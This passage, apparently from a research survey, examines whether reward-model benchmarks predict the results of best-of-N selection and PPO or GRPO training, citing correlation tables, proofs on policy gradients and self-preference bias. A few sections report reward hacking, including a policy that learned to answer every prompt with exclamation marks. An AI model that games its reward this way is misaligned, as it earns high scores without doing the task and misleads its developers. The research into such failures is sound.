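An older experiment shows how averaging can have the same effect. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used four reward models to train a 13-billion-parameter policy from Tulu 2, the same model family as the reward models. RewardBench scores ranged from 61.0 to 79.8, and the gain from best-of-16 selection ranged from 5.8 to 10.3 points. After PPO, the policies averaged between 61.6 and 62.8 over 11 tests, but their accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, ranged from 51.0 to 58.0 percent. Preference training barely changes results on some of the 11 tests, such as those of factual knowledge, so including them in the average dilutes differences on the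 others. The reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the policy with the lowest average, and that policy did not match any of the best individual results.

Among the 14 reward models without flipped preferences, PPO results span 6.2 points and best-of-16 results span 8.4, so lack of variation can't explain the last row of the correlation table. RewardBench 2 tended to rank these models in the opposite order to their PPO results, with an interval for the correlation from −0.90 to −0.31. Five mismatched models with high scores produce most of this negative correlation, so its exact size depends on the mix of reward models and isn't a reliable guide to the benchmark's usual correlation with PPO.

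#### The same pattern on other benchmarks

Malik and colleagues also ran the 17 reward models on RM-Bench, the original RewardBench and both halves of Preference Proxy Evaluations. For the 14 without flipped preferences, their published scores give these correlations:

| Benchmark | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 0.65 | −0.72 |
| RM-Bench | 0.81 | −0.72 |
| Preference Proxy Evaluations, human votes | 0.88 | −0.29 |
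| Preference Proxy Evaluations, right and wrong answers | 0.85 | −0.72 |
| RewardBench | 0.43 | −0.81 |

All five benchmarks predicted best-of-16 results better than PPO results, and none detected the mismatch. The five results are not independent, because the benchmarks' scores on the 17 reward models correlate with each other at 0.89 or more. RewardBench predicted selection least well, partly because it gave high scores (88.3 and 87.1 percent) to the two reward models trained only on Skywork data, which did poorly at selection.

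Wen and colleagues, working with other reward models, also found a higher correlation for best-of-N selection than for PPO. In *Personalized RewardBench*, however, the benchmark's rank correlation with downstream results was lower for best-of-N (0.26) than for PPO (0.37). The published values are consistent with a comparison of only six reward models, where changing the rank of one or two would reverse that difference.

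### Re-ranking a sample and moving the policy

Best-of-N selection limits the damage a reward model's mistakes can do. A response can be selected only if the policy wrote it in one of its $N$ attempts, so its probability of reaching the user is at most $N$ times its original probability:

$$P_{\text{best-of-}N}(y \mid x) \le N\,\pi(y \mid x)$$

Suppose the reward model greatly overrates a kind of response that the policy writes once in a million attempts. With $N = 16$, the user will see such a response at most 16 times in a million, however high its score, so an evaluation set loses very little by leaving such responses out.

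Reinforcement learning has no such limit. The policy that maximizes the usual objective, with its KL penalty of strength $\tau$, is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\tau}$$

Malik and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.05, so a 1-point lead in reward multiplies a response's relative probability by $e^{20}$, or about 485 million. If the one-in-a-million response scored 1 point above everything else, the optimal policy would produce it more than 99 percent of the time. Real training runs stop well before this optimum, and reward models use different scales, but the objective pulls the policy towards whatever the reward model overrates.

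*You Only Judge Once* (2026), on reward models for images and video, describes an extreme case, a GRPO run in which the policy ended up answering every prompt with repeated exclamation marks and its accuracy on a visual question-answering test fell to about zero. Two of the four configurations tried with that type of reward model ended in reward hacking, where the policy earns high scores without doing the task. A competent policy almost never writes such a response, so best-of-16 selection would hardly ever have exposed the reward model's flaw.

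Best-of-N selection can also exploit a reward model's errors, but it needs many more responses. Its KL divergence from the original policy is 1.8 for 16 responses and 5.0 for 405, and reaching 10 would take about 60,000. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compared three reward models using up to 405 responses. The standard Bradley-Terry model gave the responses it selected the highest scores, but a separate reward model used as a proxy for human preferences gave those responses the lowest scores.

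Statisticians call this problem covariate shift, where a model fitted to one kind of input has to work on another. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that if the reward model cannot represent human preferences exactly, the best fit to the initial policy's responses is generally no longer the best fit after the policy changes. Training can then miss the best policy even with unlimited preference data on the initial policy's responses.

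The shift is not always harmful. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes a reward that estimates the probability that an answer is correct. Its developers adjusted it once, on answers by four other models, and used it unchanged to train Qwen3-1.7B. Over 25,600 answers written during training, its probabilities differed from the actual share of correct answers by 7 percentage points on average, compared with 14 for a more conventional judge built on the same model. The average reward it gave never rose above the policy's true accuracy.

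### The size of the score gaps

Reinforcement learning is harder to predict in general because the policy changes during training, but this explains the result for the Llama-based reward models less well. If these models had guided the policy well at first and failed only after it had changed, an early checkpoint would probably have shown a clear gain. Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint, and for the top-scoring reward model it was only 0.4 points above the starting point. Either something was wrong from the beginning or the checkpoints were too far apart to show the early improvement.

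The Llama-based reward models could evidently rank the initial policy's responses, since they made the best selections among 16 of them. But policy-gradient training also uses the gaps between scores. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N selection but can make policy-gradient training arbitrarily slow if it scores the policy's likely responses almost alike. They built such a reward model by shrinking the gaps between the true rewards without changing their order, and it improved the policy more slowly than less accurate reward models did. In another experiment, which of several public reward models worked best depended on the starting policy, which is consistent with the lineage effect. Measuring the score gaps of the Llama-based reward models on Tulu's responses would show whether small gaps held them back in reinforcement learning.

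A more accurate judge can produce a worse policy, even within one model family. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train the same Qwen3 policy with judges of different sizes, which checked its responses against a list of criteria. Judges with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters scored 0.835, 0.851 and 0.864 on a fixed test, but the policies trained with them ranked in the opposite order, at 0.643, 0.588 and 0.506. The larger judges gave many of the policy's responses nearly the same high score, and GRPO's training signal comes only from score differences within a group of responses.

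*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared Qwen3 judges of creative writing that reason before giving a verdict with judges that answer immediately. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size on pairs of human-written stories. The researchers then used both kinds for online DPO, which keeps collecting new pairs from the current policy. The policies trained with the immediate judges peaked higher in seven of eight matched settings, by an average of 126 Elo points. They then fell 60 points from their peak by the end of training, compared with 130 for the policies trained with the reasoning judges.

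Those ratings came from a 32-billion-parameter judge that, like the judges it favoured, answers immediately, so it may share their preferences. A different judge preferred their policies in only 42 of 80 comparisons, which is too close to even to confirm the advantage. Score gaps can't be the cause here, because DPO receives only a verdict on each pair. The cause could still be the change in the kind of story being judged, from human writing to the policy's own.

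### What this means for choosing pairs

A developer who wants a reward model for best-of-N selection can reasonably start with the highest-scoring models on a benchmark. For PPO, Malik and colleagues advise against using the leading model itself. They recommend training a new reward model with the same data and settings, but starting from a model in the policy's own family. A benchmark score is therefore useful for PPO mainly for rejecting poor reward models. Other researchers have tried to change the score itself. For example, Shang and colleagues use a measure of accuracy that accounts for which ranking errors would harm training.

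The PPO experiment does not show that on-policy evaluation pairs would have worked better, because Malik and colleagues changed the reward model between runs but kept the test responses the same. The benchmarks they compared do vary somewhat in pair design, since RM-Bench and the correctness half of Preference Proxy Evaluations mostly pair responses from the same model. These two predicted PPO results no better than RewardBench 2 did, but none of the five benchmarks was built from the responses of Tulu 3 8B SFT.

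The best-of-16 results come closer to an on-policy test, since the policy to be trained wrote every response. Among the 14 reward models without flipped preferences, the best-of-16 results had a correlation of −0.54 with the PPO results. A developer who chose a reward model by its best-of-16 result would still have picked a Llama-based one. Best-of-16 selection uses only the top response, and its prompts came from the public tests instead of the PPO training data, so on-policy pairs on the training prompts could give a different result.

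## Do the responses need to come from the policy being trained?

Judging by the evidence so far, the responses probably don't need to come from the policy being trained. In the most direct comparison, Wen and colleagues found that test responses from the policy predicted PPO results slightly better than other responses did, but predicted best-of-N results worse. They also found that the quality of the test responses mattered more than which model wrote them. However, their reward models differed only in how many of the training labels had been flipped, so the experiment could easily have missed an advantage for on-policy responses.

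### The case for on-policy responses

During policy-gradient training, the reward model scores only the responses the policy writes. If it misjudges a style that the policy never uses, the error lowers its accuracy on a test set containing that style but has no effect on training. A test set of other models' responses may also lack the mistakes this policy tends to make, in which case it can't show whether the reward model catches them.

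Shang and colleagues support part of this argument with a proof. For a simplified policy, they show that wrong rewards have almost no effect on training when they fall on responses that the initial policy is very unlikely to write. The proof covers a training run of fixed length, and the longer the run, the rarer those responses have to be for the result to hold. It therefore doesn't rule out a long run finding a rare response that the reward model overrates. On-policy test sets have a similar limit, because training moves the policy away from its initial responses. When Shang and colleagues gave more weight to test items that the policy was likely to write, prediction did not consistently improve.

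Other experiments give mixed evidence. Raychev and colleagues found that creative-writing judges that were more accurate on human-written stories usually trained worse policies. Within one judge's training run, a checkpoint with 79.2 percent accuracy also trained a stronger policy than a later one with 82.3 percent. Measuring the judges' accuracy on the policy's own stories could have shown whether the switch from human-written stories explained these results, but the researchers' saved records did not identify individual responses reliably enough.

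*Calibrated Decision Rewards* provides a counterexample. It calibrated its reward only on other models' answers, yet the gap between the reward and the policy's true accuracy stayed flat throughout training. But calibrating one reward is a different task from choosing among several.

### Ten reward models, each in turn the true one

To compare sources, Wen and colleagues made ten reward models and let each one play the part of the true reward in turn.

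All ten reward models started from Llama 3 8B Instruct and learned from the same pool of about 105,000 preference pairs, but the researchers flipped a different share of the labels for each. They chose the flips so that a model trained with no flipped labels and one trained with 15 percent flipped disagree on exactly 15 percent of the pairs. Using one model as the true reward and another as the model under test gives 90 combinations.

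The starting policy was also Llama 3 8B Instruct. Wen and colleagues optimized it with each reward model, once by best-of-N selection from 1,280 responses per prompt and once by PPO without a KL penalty. They used the same 2,733 RewardBench prompts for testing the reward models and for optimizing the policy. To measure policy regret, they computed the share of the possible gain that a developer would get:

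$$\text{share of gain} = \frac{J(\pi_r) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi_{r^*}) - J(\pi_0)}$$

Here $J$ is a policy's average true reward, $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, $\pi_r$ is the policy optimized with the reward model under test, and $\pi_{r^*}$ is the policy optimized with the true reward. Suppose the starting policy averages 1.0, optimizing with the true reward raises this to 3.0, and optimizing with the model under test raises it to 2.5. The share of the true reward's gain is then 1.5/2.0, or 0.75, and the regret is 0.25. Accuracy is the share of test pairs that the true reward and the model under test rank the same way. A test set is useful if higher accuracy on it goes with a larger share of the gain.

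### On-policy responses against four other sources

For the source test, Wen and colleagues built test sets in which a single model wrote every response. The table shows the Spearman (rank) correlation between accuracy and the share of the gain:

| Source of the test responses | Best-of-N | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct (the policy) | 0.644 ± 0.038 | 0.648 ± 0.047 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.680 ± 0.030 | 0.603 ± 0.039 |
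| Mistral 7B | 0.680 ± 0.042 | 0.580 ± 0.037 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.703 ± 0.035 | 0.527 ± 0.036 |
| Original RewardBench responses | 0.753 | 0.610 |

The policy's own responses gave the lowest correlation of the five sources for best-of-N selection and the highest for PPO. But they were not the best source in either case for a developer who picks the most accurate reward model. Wen and colleagues measured how highly the resulting policy ranked among all the policies, on a scale where 1 means it was always the best. For PPO, the result was 0.551 with the policy's own responses and 0.599 with Qwen2's. For best-of-N selection, it was 0.598 with the policy's own responses and 0.658 with Vicuna's.

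The comparison with the original RewardBench responses changes both the source of the responses and the gap in quality, because many of those pairs have a larger gap than two random responses from one model. The other three models allow a fairer comparison because each of them also wrote both responses in every pair.

Matching the prompts mattered more than matching the source, at least for best-of-N selection in math. Accuracy on math prompts correlated at 0.610 with the gain on math prompts, while the correlation for accuracy on any other category was at most 0.343. This pattern did not appear with PPO.

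#### What the error bars leave out

For PPO, the on-policy responses lead the original ones by 0.038, which is less than the error bar of 0.047. They also lead Qwen2 and Mistral, but the error bars overlap. Only their lead over Vicuna, 0.121, is clearly larger than the error bars. For best-of-N selection, the on-policy responses trail the original ones by 0.109, almost three times their error bar. The original responses have no error bar because there is only one set of them.

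These error bars come from 64 test sets per source, each with the same prompts but newly drawn responses. They show how much the result depends on which responses are drawn. Each figure in the table is an average over the 64 sets, so its uncertainty is smaller than the error bar. On-policy responses therefore probably did predict these particular PPO runs a little better.

This result might not hold if the experiment were repeated, because the error bars leave out the variation between reward models and between PPO runs. The 90 combinations reuse the same ten reward models and ten PPO-trained policies. Ten independent data points with a correlation of 0.648 would have a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.91. In a separate experiment on the KL penalty, Wen and colleagues report a correlation of 0.484 for the same reward models with no penalty, instead of 0.610. They don't explain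 the difference, which is larger than the gap between the best and worst sources in the PPO column.

The lack of a KL penalty may also have put on-policy responses at a disadvantage. Without the penalty, a policy is free to drift and soon stops writing responses like those in the test set. With a penalty of 0.05, the correlation between accuracy and PPO results rose from 0.484 to 0.669, but Wen and colleagues did not repeat the comparison of response sources with a penalty.

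#### Limits of flipped labels

A reward model trained with more randomly flipped labels will probably be less accurate on responses from any source, including Llama, Vicuna and RewardBench, so almost any test set will put the ten models in roughly the right order. Under this design, the source of the responses can make little difference to the ranking.

Real reward models have more specific weaknesses. For example, the order of the reward models that Razin and colleagues trained changed depending on which model generated the responses they ranked. The ten models also all share the policy's base model, so they can't reproduce the mismatch that made PPO perform poorly with the top scorers on RewardBench 2.

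Wen and colleagues tried two other ways of making reward models differ, both with best-of-N selection. They varied the size of the Qwen2.5 base model from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters in one group, and the amount of training data in the other. Accuracy predicted the gain much less well in the second group. How well a test predicts therefore depends partly on what makes the reward models differ, and the comparison of response sources covers only random label noise.

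### Quality mattered more than source

The correlations varied by source but were no higher for the policy's own responses, so Wen and colleagues suspected that response quality explained the differences. They ranked many responses to each prompt by the true reward and grouped them into bins by rank, such as places 5 to 10. They built test sets by drawing the chosen responses from one bin and the rejected responses from another.

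The most predictive combination of chosen and rejected responses depended on the optimization method. Accuracy predicted best-of-N results most closely when the chosen responses were middling and the rejected ones poor. It predicted PPO results most closely when the chosen responses were among the best and the rejected ones middling. The most predictive pairs did not consist of two top responses in either case, so this experiment does not support making pairs as close as possible. Label errors can't explain that result, because every label came from the true reward.

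The results for responses from different models fit the same pattern. Vicuna 7B, from 2023, is generally the weakest of the four models. Its responses were the best of the four at predicting best-of-N results and the worst at predicting PPO results. Llama 3's responses did the opposite. Their small advantage in predicting PPO results may therefore come from their quality rather than from Llama 3 being the policy.

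Wen and colleagues attribute the difference to how strongly each method optimizes. They argue that PPO pushes the policy towards responses that the true reward ranks highly, so the reward model's accuracy on those responses matters most, while best-of-N selection optimizes less strongly. This is plausible for PPO but harder to accept for best-of-N selection from 1,280 responses. If scores are normally distributed and the reward model's scores correlate at only 0.5 with the true reward, the response it picks would still average about 1.65 standard deviations above the mean in true quality, better than 95 percent of what the policy writes. Middling and poor responses would rarely compete for selection. Accuracy on them may predict the outcome simply because pairs with a moderate gap in quality are a good test of how noisy a reward model is.

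### Errors among the best responses

*Chasing the Tail* gives a theoretical reason to focus on good responses. It describes each response's true quality by its percentile among the initial policy's responses, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and assumes that the reward model's scores are spread in the same way. A function $f$ turns the true percentile into the reward model's score. If training reaches the optimum of the usual objective with a KL penalty of strength $\tau$, the policy's expected win rate against the initial policy is

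$$\text{win rate} = \frac{\int_0^1 f^{-1}(u)\, e^{u/\tau}\, du}{\tau\,(e^{1/\tau} - 1)}$$

Here $f^{-1}(u)$ is the true percentile of responses that the reward model scores $u$. The factor $e^{u/\tau}$ gives far more weight to responses with high scores. With $\tau = 0.1$, a response at the top of the reward model's ranking gets about 22,000 times the weight of one at the bottom, and the top tenth gets 63 percent of the total weight. The KL divergence from the initial policy depends only on $\tau$, so different errors can be compared at the same divergence.

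The formula gives the following win rates for reward models that reverse the order of some responses and rank the others correctly. The initial policy would score 0.50.

| Responses in reverse order | KL 0.65 ($\tau = 0.2$) | KL 1.3 ($\tau = 0.1$) | KL 2.0 ($\tau = 0.05$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Bottom half | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Top half | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Top tenth | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
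| All except the top tenth | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.84 |

Reversing a reward model's ranking of the bottom half of responses causes almost no loss, but reversing the top half causes a large loss that grows as the policy moves further (overoptimization). A reward model that ranks only the top tenth correctly is useless when the policy moves a short distance but recovers when the policy moves further.

Reversing the order of only the top tenth of responses does limited harm, because those responses are similar in quality. On this percentile scale, it lowers quality by at most 0.1. The theory therefore supports testing reward models on good responses, but gives less reason to test the finest distinctions among the very best.

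The theory also leaves out a common kind of error. In the theory, the score is a function of true quality, so two equally good responses always get the same score. A reward model that favours length would break this assumption.

#### Evidence from trained policies

*Chasing the Tail* uses rubrics, which are checklists of criteria for a good response to each prompt. GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and refined them by comparing pairs of responses. The reward is the weighted share of the criteria that a response meets. The researchers measured how often each set of rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1's preferences on lower-quality and higher-quality pairs. The policy, Qwen3-8B-Base, wrote the lower-quality pairs, so they are on-policy. A stronger model, Qwen3-8B, wrote the higher-quality pairs.

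| Pairs used to refine the rubrics | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the stronger model's responses | Trained policy's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2% | 40.3% | 31.3% |
| One, from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 67.9% | 42.2% | 33.5% |
| One, from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.7% | 45.8% | 36.8% |
| Four, from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.9% | 49.2% | 38.7% |
| Four, from several strong models | 69.8% | 47.9% | 39.7% |

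The win rates are against Qwen3-8B on general prompts. Accuracy on the stronger model's responses is below 50 percent because the researchers counted ties as errors, and rubrics often give two good responses the same score.

The second and third rows support the theory most clearly. Refining the rubrics with a pair from the stronger Gemini model instead of the weaker one raised accuracy on high-quality responses but slightly lowered it on the policy's own responses. The trained policy improved, so a developer who tested only on-policy pairs would have chosen the worse rubrics.

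Across all five rows, though, the two accuracies match the win rates about equally well. Ranking the rubrics by either accuracy gives the same order as ranking them by win rate, apart from one swap. Each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so some of the differences between rows could be due to chance.

Longer training runs on health and finance prompts also supported this. With the initial rubrics, or rubrics refined with one pair, win rates peaked early and then fell quickly. With rubrics refined using four varied pairs from strong models, the decline came much later. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged which responses won, which may have favoured the refined rubrics. But scores on HealthBench, whose criteria come from experts, also rose from 0.300 with the initial rubrics to 0.351 with the most refined ones.

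#### A policy rarely writes its best responses

It is hard to test a reward model on excellent responses from the policy being trained, because the policy rarely writes them. Only 1 in 100 of its responses is in its own top 1 percent, so collecting a pair takes about 200 samples and a reliable way to recognize them. Such responses become common if training succeeds, but because they are rare beforehand, *Chasing the Tail* gets its excellent responses from stronger models.

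When both responses in a pair come from the same strong model, that model's style can't indicate which one is better. Such a pair is off-policy, but it may resemble the trained policy's responses more closely than two typical samples from the initial policy would.

### One model or several?

Malik and colleagues built single-model and mixed-model versions of their factuality section, and the two would rank reward models similarly overall. But their correlation of 0.85 leaves 28 percent of the variation unexplained, so reward models with close scores could swap ranks. The experiment covered only factuality and did not compare the two versions with training results. Kim and colleagues made that comparison for math and found an advantage in using wrong solutions from several models.

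#### Reward models favour their own base model's text

Malik and colleagues mixed models partly because reward models slightly prefer text from their own base model or its family. To measure this preference, they had reward models built on Tulu, Llama and Qwen rank eight language models' responses to 977 prompts. They then compared the ranks each group gave its own base model's responses with the ranks the other groups gave them.

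The bias remained when Malik and colleagues separated the reward models by training data. The training data also had an effect. Reward models trained on Tulu's preference data, which include responses by Tulu, favoured Tulu's responses more than models trained on Skywork data did.

All the groups ranked the same responses, so differences in quality between the eight language models can't produce this pattern by themselves. But the experiment can't show that the preference is a mistake. A Qwen-based reward model might rank Qwen's math answers higher because it is better at recognizing correct math. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) handles this problem by using gold judgments as the standard of quality. If a judge gives its own responses a higher win rate than the gold judgments do, the excess is self-preference. The paper found such an excess in two reasoning models built on Qwen2.5-32B. Both models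 give verdicts in words, so it is unknown whether reward models that output a number show the same excess.

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) suggests a possible cause. It found lasting differences in the values favoured by reward models that were built on different base models but trained with identical data and settings. It traced the differences to the probabilities that the base models assign to text. A language model usually assigns high probability to its own writing, so a reward model built on it might also inherit a preference for that writing. However, the experiments did not test self-preference.

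#### How this could bias a test set

Suppose the chosen response's lead on content is normally distributed with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model adds 0.5 to any response from its own base model. It will rank 84 percent of pairs correctly when the same model wrote both responses, because the bonus cancels out. It will rank 93 percent correctly when its base model wrote only the chosen response, and 69 percent when its base model wrote only the rejected one. A reward model's accuracy can therefore differ by 24 points depending on which response its base model wrote.

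Taking every response from the policy removes this constant bonus, but a reward model's preference for probable text could still distort the results. The reward model would favour the policy's most typical answer to a prompt over an unusual one. If the reward model and the policy share a base model, this would raise the reward model's accuracy on prompts the policy usually gets right and lower it on prompts the policy usually gets wrong. Reward models from other families would be less affected, so the test could rank the families unfairly.

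This is a serious problem for a public benchmark, which has to serve many policies. It matters less to a developer testing reward models for one policy, since the same preference will also affect that policy's training. A public benchmark can limit both kinds of bias by taking all the responses to a prompt from one model and using different models for different prompts, as Malik and colleagues did for precise instructions.

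### Within-model and cross-model accuracy in robot video

Hong, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *ACWM-RM*, report accuracy separately for pairs of videos from one model and pairs from two. The policies are world models, which take a robot's planned movements and generate a video of the result. Four existing reward models infer the movements from a video and compare them with the plan. Hong and colleagues also trained their own reward model, ACWM-RM.

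For each plan, four world models generated several videos. The researchers ranked these by how closely the robot arm followed its recorded path, then paired videos from the same world model and from different ones.

| Reward model | Familiar tasks: one model | Familiar tasks: two models | New tasks: one model | New tasks: two models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-IDM | 69.3% | 73.8% | 70.2% | 66.8% |
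| GR00T-IDM | 52.4% | 52.7% | 51.9% | 52.3% |
| TAP-IDM | 58.5% | 58.0% | 55.7% | 58.3% |
| J-IDM | 58.3% | 57.9% | 57.8% | 55.7% |
| ACWM-RM | 90.5% | 93.3% | 86.2% | 84.3% |

Pairs from two models were easier than pairs from one model in five of the ten comparisons and harder in the other five, so the number of models made no consistent difference. The largest difference, 4.5 points for EVA-IDM on familiar tasks, changed direction on new tasks.

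Switching from real to generated videos made a much larger difference. EVA-IDM, the best of the four existing reward models, had an accuracy of 86.1 percent on real videos and 70.0 percent on generated ones. Part of this drop may come from the type of pair, since the real-video test compared two plans for one video, while the generated-video test compared two videos for one plan.

Hong and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train one of the four world models, DreamDojo-2B. Its score for following the plan was 14.84 before training, 13.21 after training with EVA-IDM as the reward, and 16.41 after training with ACWM-RM. High accuracy on real videos therefore didn't reliably predict how well a reward would work in training, and here the test on the kind of video the policy produces gave a useful warning. The published accuracies combine all four world models, so they don't show whether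 DreamDojo-2B's own videos would have given a better warning than the other models' videos.

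## Which ranking errors affect policy-gradient training?

A ranking error does the most damage when it raises the score of a poor response that the policy often writes, or lowers the score of an excellent one that the policy has not yet learned to write. Many other errors do little harm, and a few speed up training. Shang and colleagues derived these results for a simplified policy and used them to design a measure of accuracy that does not count some harmless errors. This measure usually predicted training results better than plain accuracy did, but still poorly. Giving more weight to responses that the policy is likely to write did not reliably improve the predictions, which weakens the argument for on-policy pairs.

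### How a score changes the policy

The simplest version of the theory has one prompt and gives each possible response $y$ its own adjustable number $\theta_y$, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$\pi(y) = \frac{e^{\theta_y}}{\sum_z e^{\theta_z}}$$

Policy-gradient training moves the logits in the direction that raises the policy's average reward, $V = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)$, most quickly. Without a KL penalty or sampling noise, each logit changes at the rate

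$$\frac{d\theta_y}{dt} = \frac{\partial V}{\partial \theta_y} = \pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - V\big)$$

A response's logit rises if the response scores above the policy's current average and falls if it scores below. The logit changes faster when the policy generates the response more often.

Training uses the reward model's scores $r_P$, but the developer cares about the true rewards $r_G$. If $V_P$ and $V_G$ are the policy's averages under the two, the chain rule gives the rate at which true quality changes:

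$$\frac{dV_G}{dt} = \sum_y \pi(y)^2\,\big(r_G(y) - V_G\big)\big(r_P(y) - V_P\big)$$

A response contributes to progress when both of its rewards are above average or both are below, and works against progress when one is above and the other below. Because the formula squares the response's probability, rare responses contribute very little. A wrong score on a rare response also shifts $V_P$, but only in proportion to the response's probability, so this effect also vanishes as the response becomes rarer.

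### Three responses and four sets of scores

Suppose a policy writes response A with probability 0.60, B with 0.39 and C with 0.01. Their true rewards are 0.5, 0.6 and 1.0, so the average is 0.544. A and B are nearly tied, and C is the best response by far. The table shows what happens with four sets of scores:

| Scores | A | B | C | Initial rate of change in true reward | Response the policy ends up writing |
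|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.0 | +0.00119 | C |
| A and B swapped | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.0 | −0.00109 | C |
| C at 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 | +0.00108 | B |
| A and B at 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | +0.00012 | C |

Swapping the scores of the near-tied pair, A and B, makes true reward fall at first, almost as fast as it would have risen with the correct scores. The policy writes A or B 99 percent of the time, so their order determines which one it shifts toward first. But true reward can't fall below 0.5, and it recovers once the policy discovers C.

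Scoring C at 0 does less harm early in training than the other error, slowing the initial gain by only about a tenth. But C's logit falls for as long as training continues, and the policy converges to B, with a true reward of 0.6 instead of 1.0. Which error is worse therefore depends on how long training runs.

The same formula shows why mistakes among poor responses rarely matter. If two responses both score below the policy's average, $V_P$, both logits fall, whichever score is higher. Both responses also stay below the average, because $V_P$ never falls when training follows the exact gradient. The exception is a good response wrongly scored below the average, like C here.

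### When a low score for a mediocre response helps

Even correct scores can slow training. In the example, B's logit initially rises almost five times as fast as C's because the policy writes B much more often. In a numerical solution of the equations, C's probability stays near 1 percent for the first 100 units of training time, while B's climbs to about 90 percent. C reaches 50 percent only after about 290 units.

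If the reward model scores both A and B at 0, C is the only response above the average, and its probability reaches 50 percent after about 70 units. True reward rises more slowly at first, but the policy reaches the best response about four times sooner. Lowering only B's score would not have this effect, because A would then be above the average and the policy would shift toward A instead.

Shang and colleagues prove a general version of this result for a policy with one excellent response, one mediocre response and otherwise bad ones. Training can take longer with correct scores than with a low score for the mediocre response, and the extra time can grow without limit as the excellent response becomes rarer. If $p$ is the excellent response's initial probability, training takes at least on the order of $p^{-14/13}$ with correct scores and at most on the order of $p^{-1}$ with the low score.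 The guaranteed ratio between these times grows slowly, only doubling when the excellent response becomes 10,000 times rarer.

Language models don't have a separate logit for each response, so making one response more likely also affects similar ones. Shang and colleagues extend the proof to this case. When the mediocre response resembles the excellent one, moving towards it need not delay training, and if the two are extremely similar, the policy may need the mediocre response's reward to reach the excellent one. When making the mediocre response more likely makes the excellent one less likely, the delay grows and may become permanent. A low score therefore helps mainly when the mediocre response leads the policy away from the best one.

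They also tested the idea on a real model, using GRPO to train Qwen3-1.7B on prompts with two constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave half credit for each constraint, and the other gave credit only for meeting both. When one constraint was much easier for the initial policy, the policy could end up learning only that one with half credit, but could learn both with the all-or-nothing reward. However, in about half of the all-or-nothing runs in this setting, the policy learned neither constraint because it too rarely wrote a response that met both.

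### An accuracy measure that forgives some errors

Plain ranking accuracy treats every error alike. Shang and colleagues propose harm-aware accuracy, which overlooks an error if every rejected response scores below the policy's average:

$$\mathrm{HAcc}(r;\mathcal{S}) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|} \sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-_1,\dots,y^-_K)\in\mathcal{S}} \mathbb{1}\Big[\max_k r(x,y^-_k) < \max\big\{r(x,y^+),\, \bar V(x)\big\}\Big]$$

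Here $\bar V(x)$ is the reward model's average score on ten responses that the initial policy writes to the prompt. In the Moon example, the highest rejected response scored 2.3 and the chosen one 2.1, so the item failed. If the policy's responses average 2.5, the item passes, because training would not push the policy toward either response, but if they average 1.8, the item still fails.

The measure counts some ranking errors as correct but never counts a correct ranking as an error, so it is never lower than plain accuracy. It therefore misses one kind of harm that the theory predicts. Suppose a bad response scores below the best response but above the average. The item passes because the ranking is correct, yet the policy may stall on the bad response if it produces that response often.

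It can also miss a serious error. In the three-response example with C at 0, an item with C as the chosen response and A as the rejected one passes because A's score of 0.5 is below the policy's average of 0.534. But the policy will never learn to write C from this reward model.

Shang and colleagues also tried weighting each item by how likely the policy is to write its responses:

$$w \propto \bar\pi(y^+ \mid x)\prod_k \bar\pi(y^-_k \mid x), \qquad \bar\pi(y \mid x) = \pi(y \mid x)^{1/|y|}$$

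The exponent, where $|y|$ is the number of tokens, turns the probability of a whole response into an average per token. This keeps long responses from getting almost no weight, but it also makes the weights differ much less than the theory implies. For example, if two 300-token responses have average token probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, the policy is about $10^{24}$ times as likely to write the first, but its factor in the weight is only 1.2 times as large.

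### Four policies and 13 reward models

To test these measures, Shang and colleagues trained four policies with each of 13 public reward models, three times per combination. They used RLOO on prompts from UltraFeedback. They used another reward model, ArmoRM, to provide the true rewards and relabel the test pairs. They measured accuracy on 500 of the training prompts and again on RewardBench 2 without its Ties subset.

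The published scores give these rank correlations between each measure and the gain in true reward:

| Policy | Plain | Harm-aware | Plain, weighted | Harm-aware, weighted | Plain, on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.30 | −0.24 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | −0.11 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.34 | −0.40 |
| OLMo 2 1B SFT | −0.21 | −0.18 | −0.07 | 0.12 | −0.89 |
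| Qwen3 1.7B Base | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.18 |

Harm-aware accuracy predicted the gains better for both Llama policies and barely better for OLMo, but made no difference for Qwen. Because Qwen is a base model without instruction training, its responses probably score so low that almost no test response falls below their average. Shang and colleagues report that every correlation in this experiment stayed below 0.4. With 13 reward models, a correlation of 0.3 has a 95 percent interval from about −0.3 to 0.7, so even the better measures may have no predictive value.

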